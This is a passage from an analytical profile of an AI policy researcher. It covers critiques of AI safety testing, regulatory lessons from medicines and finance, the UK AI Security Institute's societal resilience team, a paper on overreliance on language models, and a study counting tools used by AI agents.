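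The post's own criticism of evaluations strengthens the government's case. If developers can manipulate the tests and a small update can make the results obsolete, a regulator that relied on them might block the wrong model. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle reply that the power to refuse approval gives regulators leverage to improve the tests. That may be true in the long run, but it does not settle what a regulator should do before good tests exist. Their case for compulsory access is stronger, because testers need to examine models to develop better methods.

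Strait was more moderate in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, where he said current methods "can provide useful insights" but the field lacked robust standards.

AISI says it now tests leading systems before their public release and works with companies to make them safer. It is still a research organisation within a government department, which is very different from the approval system the post called for.

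### Lessons from other regulated sectors

*New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) examined how well Britain regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. Strait and Birtwistle made "substantive contributions" but were not authors. Outside experts wrote a case study of each sector, and the project included 28 interviews and three roundtables.

Each sector offered a different model for regulating AI. A drug company must satisfy regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Financial regulators also look beyond individual companies, and use stress tests to see whether banks could survive a crisis. Smakman and Davies suggest that AI regulators may need similar tests for effects across society. The Climate Change Act 2008 places duties on the government. Campaigners have gone to court over inadequate plans, sometimes forcing ministers to revise them.

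Smakman and Davies draw six lessons:

1. Regulators need independence, money and legal powers that last.
2. Public bodies should lead the development of safety tests, because companies may manipulate tests they design themselves.
3. Asking a safety regulator to promote innovation or growth as well can weaken its work without much public benefit.
4. Several independent institutions should watch one another, so that no single interest gains too much influence.
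5. Regulators should monitor AI products after release, because their behaviour can change with new data.
6. People whom AI has harmed need somewhere to complain, such as an ombudsman.

The fifth lesson comes with a warning that regulators in some of these sectors had not monitored products very effectively. Smakman and Davies blame this partly on a lack of resources.

*Safety first?* estimated that effective safety regulation usually costs more than £100 million a year and suggested that industry might have to pay. In *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that such payments could give companies more influence over their regulators.

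The three sectors are useful examples but a poor test of whether AI needs this much regulation. The institute chose them partly because people already cited them as models for AI, and it did not compare them with a lightly regulated industry. Smakman and Davies accept that their findings are partial and that none of the sectors is equivalent to AI.

### How well organisations manage AI risks

Strait served on an expert panel organised by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG. The panel considered whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI, the subject of the Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*. Strait strongly disagreed that they were, for three reasons given on the Review's page about Strait.

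Strait's first reason was the lack of clear and consistent methods. More auditing tools had become available, but organisations often took no meaningful action after an audit. His second was that mostly well-resourced organisations were doing this work, and only as the need arose. Without a legal requirement, others could treat it as an optional cost. Finally, Strait said it was unclear whether even the well-resourced organisations had reduced their risks.

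The New York interviews support the first reason. The third reason is weaker because a lack of evidence that risk management works does not show that it fails.

Strait was more optimistic about the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. According to a later version of the MIT Sloan Management Review page, Strait agreed that organisations would be ready for the Act's requirements as they took effect over the following 12 months. Large companies were already preparing, and Strait could imagine organisations of every size complying within one or two years.

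The two answers are consistent if companies fail to act mainly because they have no legal reason to. But New York's employers had a legal duty, and the law's vague wording let many of them decide that it did not apply to them. Strait's optimism about Europe likewise depended on clear guidance from the EU's new AI Office, which had only just begun hiring.

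## Studying AI in use at the UK AI Security Institute

In spring 2025 Strait joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which Strait had criticised a year earlier. A mirror of Strait's Bluesky account has a post dated 13 April 2025 about starting at AISI the next day. The job was to lead a team on societal resilience, AISI's name for its work on risks that arise as people adopt advanced AI widely, and on how society can withstand them.

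The latest evidence of Strait's position comes from early 2026. The revised version of *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which Strait co-wrote, cites research from 2026 and lists Strait at AISI. Stein (2026) thanks Strait for advice in *How are AI agents used?*, an AISI study from March. Neither paper gives Strait's job title, so it is unconfirmed whether Strait still leads the team in late 2026.

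### AISI's remit and change of name

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. It tests AI models, briefs policymakers and funds outside research.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, covers six areas of risk: cyber-attacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, AI systems that act without proper human control, AI's influence on people, and societal resilience. AISI gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced systems make them worse.

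The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety grants open*. The government's press release, cited in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), was titled "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver plan for change".

Critics thought the new name signalled a narrower focus. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, the change removed civil society's concerns from AISI's scope and gave people affected by AI fewer ways to challenge decisions. The Center for AI Policy considered the name itself much less important, but its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* warned American policymakers against looking only at misuse, comparing this to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring the aeroplane's safety. When AISI later appointed a former AI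 chief of the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment as a sign that the focus on national security would last.

AISI says it has "evolved and sharpened" its research as AI, its risks and governments' priorities have changed. The agenda goes well beyond misuse. It includes AI systems that escape human control, job losses and unreliable outputs that endanger people's health, so the claim that it has dropped civil society's concerns is too strong. But none of its six areas is about discrimination or public participation, which Strait had studied at the Ada Lovelace Institute.

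AISI still lacks the legal powers that *Safety first?* called for. It was set up without legislation, and if a company refuses to let it test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out.

### The societal resilience team

AISI called societal resilience a new research activity for 2025. The team explained its approach on 24 July, three months after Strait's arrival, in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*. The post does not name Strait. It begins from the view that the greatest risks of a new technology usually come from how people deploy and adopt it. The team chose four priorities:

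- **Critical overreliance:** people who run energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications networks come to depend on AI for important decisions, which could lead to accidents or widespread failures.
- **Emotional dependence:** users, particularly young or vulnerable people, form unhealthy attachments to AI companions and become easier to manipulate.
- **Fraud and crime:** criminals use AI to produce more convincing scams, faster and in greater numbers.
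- **Financial instability:** AI agents, which are systems that take actions for their users, make interconnected decisions that cause a market crash or a shortage of cash.

The team also watches AI's effects on jobs, public information, schools, healthcare and justice. It chose the four priorities because they cover serious harms that current or near-future AI could cause, and because it thought it could track those harms and do something about them. This is a sensible rule for a new team, but it favours harms like fraud, which leaves payment records, over harms like a gradual loss of skill, which may leave no data that anyone collects.

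The team planned to collect data from websites, run experiments on how people use AI, and conduct interviews, case studies and field observations. It wanted to know which sectors and groups use AI and for which tasks, including uses that an employer has not approved or a developer did not expect. It would then study who is most vulnerable, develop indicators of whether a risk is growing, and test possible remedies.

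AISI's blog feed shows four posts labelled societal resilience from July 2025 to April 2026. Two were about crime, although crime is a separate area in the research agenda. The later of the two, from February 2026, presented a way to measure how much text-based AI models can help with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience, according to its *Blog* page.

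### Paying for outside research

AISI was already funding work on these problems, under the name "systemic AI safety", before Strait arrived. It invited applications in October 2024 and announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each on 3 April 2025, eleven days before he started. AISI had therefore chosen the projects before he joined, though they were due to run for a year after that.

More than 300 teams had applied, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI made the final choice. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham received money to work out how to investigate and learn from AI accidents. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London studied how workplaces can counter systemic risks, and the Health and Safety Executive's research centre looked at AI in high-hazard industries.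 These projects are further evidence that AISI remained interested in AI's effects on society after changing its name.

The Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025, was broader. It had £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and the societal resilience team used it to support research on its four priorities. According to AISI's *Grants* page, universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000 for work that would not happen otherwise. Shortlisted applicants developed their full proposals with a member of AISI's staff. This probably made the projects more useful to the government, but it also gave AISI some influence over research that might be critical of its approach. The fund also covered technical subjects, and it is unclear how much of the money went to societal resilience.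 It has since closed to applications, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

### Overreliance on AI

Strait's main publication at AISI so far is the paper on overreliance, first posted in September 2025. Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford led a group of 17 authors from universities, AISI and companies including OpenAI and Apple. The two from AISI were Strait and Merlin Stein, who is also at Oxford. The author list does not show what Strait contributed.

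Overreliance means depending on an AI system more than its reliability warrants. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. A programmer who distrusts a chatbot's code may still use it to save time, and its security flaws will be just as bad as if the programmer had trusted it.

The immediate risk to individuals is a serious mistake. Lawyers have filed a court brief that cited six cases an AI model had made up, and doctors or patients might follow wrong medical advice. Over the years, people may also lose skills they no longer practise. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this worse than losing mental arithmetic to the calculator, because calculators, unlike language models, are almost always right, and because people need judgment and critical thinking for nearly everything, including checking the model's output.

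The danger for society is that many people make the same mistake at once. If several hospitals or infrastructure operators buy the same system and all check it poorly, one fault can affect them all. Trading systems that misread the same news could cause a sudden crash. Ibrahim and colleagues also worry that people who take advice and ideas from the same few models will begin to write and think alike.

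#### Three gaps in measurement

Researchers have usually measured reliance by asking people a question, showing them the AI's answer and letting them change their own. They may count how often people switch to the AI's answer or, for numerical questions, measure how far people move towards it. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the "weight of advice" is 0.5.

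Ibrahim and colleagues identify three reasons why these measures work badly for language models:

1. **Conversations have no single moment of decision.** The user and the model go back and forth, and the model may influence how the user thinks about a problem without ever recommending anything.
2. **Answers are long and often partly right.** A user may accept an argument but reject its conclusion, or keep one paragraph and delete the next.
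3. **People use the same model for very different things.** A fact is right or wrong, but there is no agreed correct answer to whether someone should leave a partner or change career.

For the first two problems, they propose tracking reliance across a whole conversation and comparing the user's draft with the final text to see how much of the model's wording or meaning survives. They also want researchers to record whether users click on sources, ask follow-up questions or become overconfident. A user who relies heavily on a model and checks nothing may be overrelying even if the answers are right.

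They address the third problem by looking at outcomes, sometimes days or weeks later, and define overreliance as relying on the model and failing to achieve the desired result. This is the weakest part of the paper, because they judge a decision by how it turned out. Their definition would include a patient who sensibly followed a very reliable system and was unlucky, but miss one who blindly followed a bad system and was lucky. It also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance and gets it has achieved the goal, even if the reassurance was false. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring well-being as well, but that would catch only some of these cases.

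#### Remedies

Developers could train models to express doubt when they are likely to be wrong. Current training can make them sound confident instead, because raters often prefer confident answers. Designers could explain a system's limits before people use it, require an extra click before an important decision, or remove features that make software seem human, such as typing indicators. Users could learn where models tend to fail from plain summaries instead of technical test scores.

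The extra click is easy to add, but it slows down careful users as well as careless ones, and people may learn to ignore it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which such features changed how much people relied on AI. They did not test the remedies themselves or compare their drawbacks.

They also argue that education and regulation can have only limited effect without better measurements and better-designed systems. A regulator cannot enforce a rule against overreliance without a way to detect it. New York's hiring law had a similar weakness because its definitions were vague.

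#### What evidence the argument rests on

This is a position paper, so most of its support comes from other researchers' studies. Its own evidence is a count of incidents involving all kinds of AI, not just language models. The authors used three language models to classify whether 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, involved overreliance, based on their titles and descriptions. All three models classified 147 of the reports, or about 11%, as involving overreliance. The number rose as more people used AI.

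One author classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on 78. Ibrahim and colleagues call this moderate agreement, good enough to describe a trend but not to support precise comparisons. They say they chose 50 incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance and 50 that the models had not, but their results table gives the models' share as 37%, not the 50% that this selection would give.

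A collection of reported incidents can't show how common overreliance is. Journalists are more likely to notice a lawyer's invented citations than a student's slow loss of skill, and the database does not record how often people used AI without trouble. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of harm is limited, but attribute this partly to poor measurement and say that society should not wait for slow, possibly irreversible harms to become obvious. This is a good reason to fund better studies, but a much weaker reason to adopt expensive remedies now.

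They also argue that better AI won't solve the problem, because the remaining errors will be harder to spot. This is plausible, but total harm will fall only if errors become rare faster than people stop checking, and the paper has no data on that.

### Counting the tools that AI agents use

AISI's study of agents is much more quantitative. It appeared in March 2026 under the societal resilience label, but Stein is its only author. Stein thanks Strait and Chris Summerfield, AISI's research director, for "extensive advice throughout the project".

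An AI agent needs tools, which are functions it can call to act outside the model, such as by searching a database or sending an email. Developers often bundle tools into small programs called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Many developers publish these servers online, where anyone can count them.

Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject entries that were not servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

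The same model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or moving money. The model also classified each server by whether it gave access to one restricted service or to an open environment such as the web, and matched tools to work tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

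Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 78% of the time on the broad field of work. But they often disagreed with one another about the field of work, so the figures for it are less certain.

| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
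| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

AISI's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives 24% as the starting share for action tools, which makes little difference to the trend. Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads.

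Most action tools were for medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems management, but finance had an unusually large number for high-stakes jobs. Stein based the stakes ratings on a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation, so the ratings describe the job, not the tool. For example, a tool linked to medicine might process images but be unable to prescribe anything.

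#### Why a download is not a use

Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not that an agent ever called its tools. One developer may install the same server repeatedly on new machines, while a company may install it once and use it thousands of times. The figures also miss servers that run remotely, connectors built into chatbots and companies' private tools.

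Calculating the shares for different types of tool also requires assuming that each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has one tool for reading a page and nine for clicking and typing, each installation adds one use to perception and nine to action. A few popular servers with many action tools could therefore account for much of the rise in the action share.

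Smithery's records of actual use provide a partial check on the download data. IT tools made up 80% of use there, compared with 90% of downloads, which supports the main finding about software but suggests that downloads overrepresent developers. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. AISI is less careful in its summary, where it writes that action tools "now represent the majority of use".

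The geographical results are weaker still. They come from one download site, popular in the West, and cover 528 servers with action tools. Stein puts the American share at about half in the results section and at 57% in the conclusion.

The study is more useful as an early warning than as a measure of what agents do. AISI developed it with the Bank of England, where Andrew Walters worked on making it useful to the government. The Bank's regulators want to know whether agents are starting to make payments, especially cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse. The rise from 47 payment servers to 1,578 gives the Bank a reason to interview companies and ask for their transaction data, though it does not show how much money has moved. The rise is also the kind of numerical evidence that Floridi and Strait found missing from ethical foresight in 2020.

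An agent can use a browser tool to book a train or to download malicious software, and counting browser tools doesn't show which. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", published instructions that tell an agent how to combine tools for a particular job. Counting tools may not work for long, because agents may begin to write their own whenever they need them, which could leave no public record to count.
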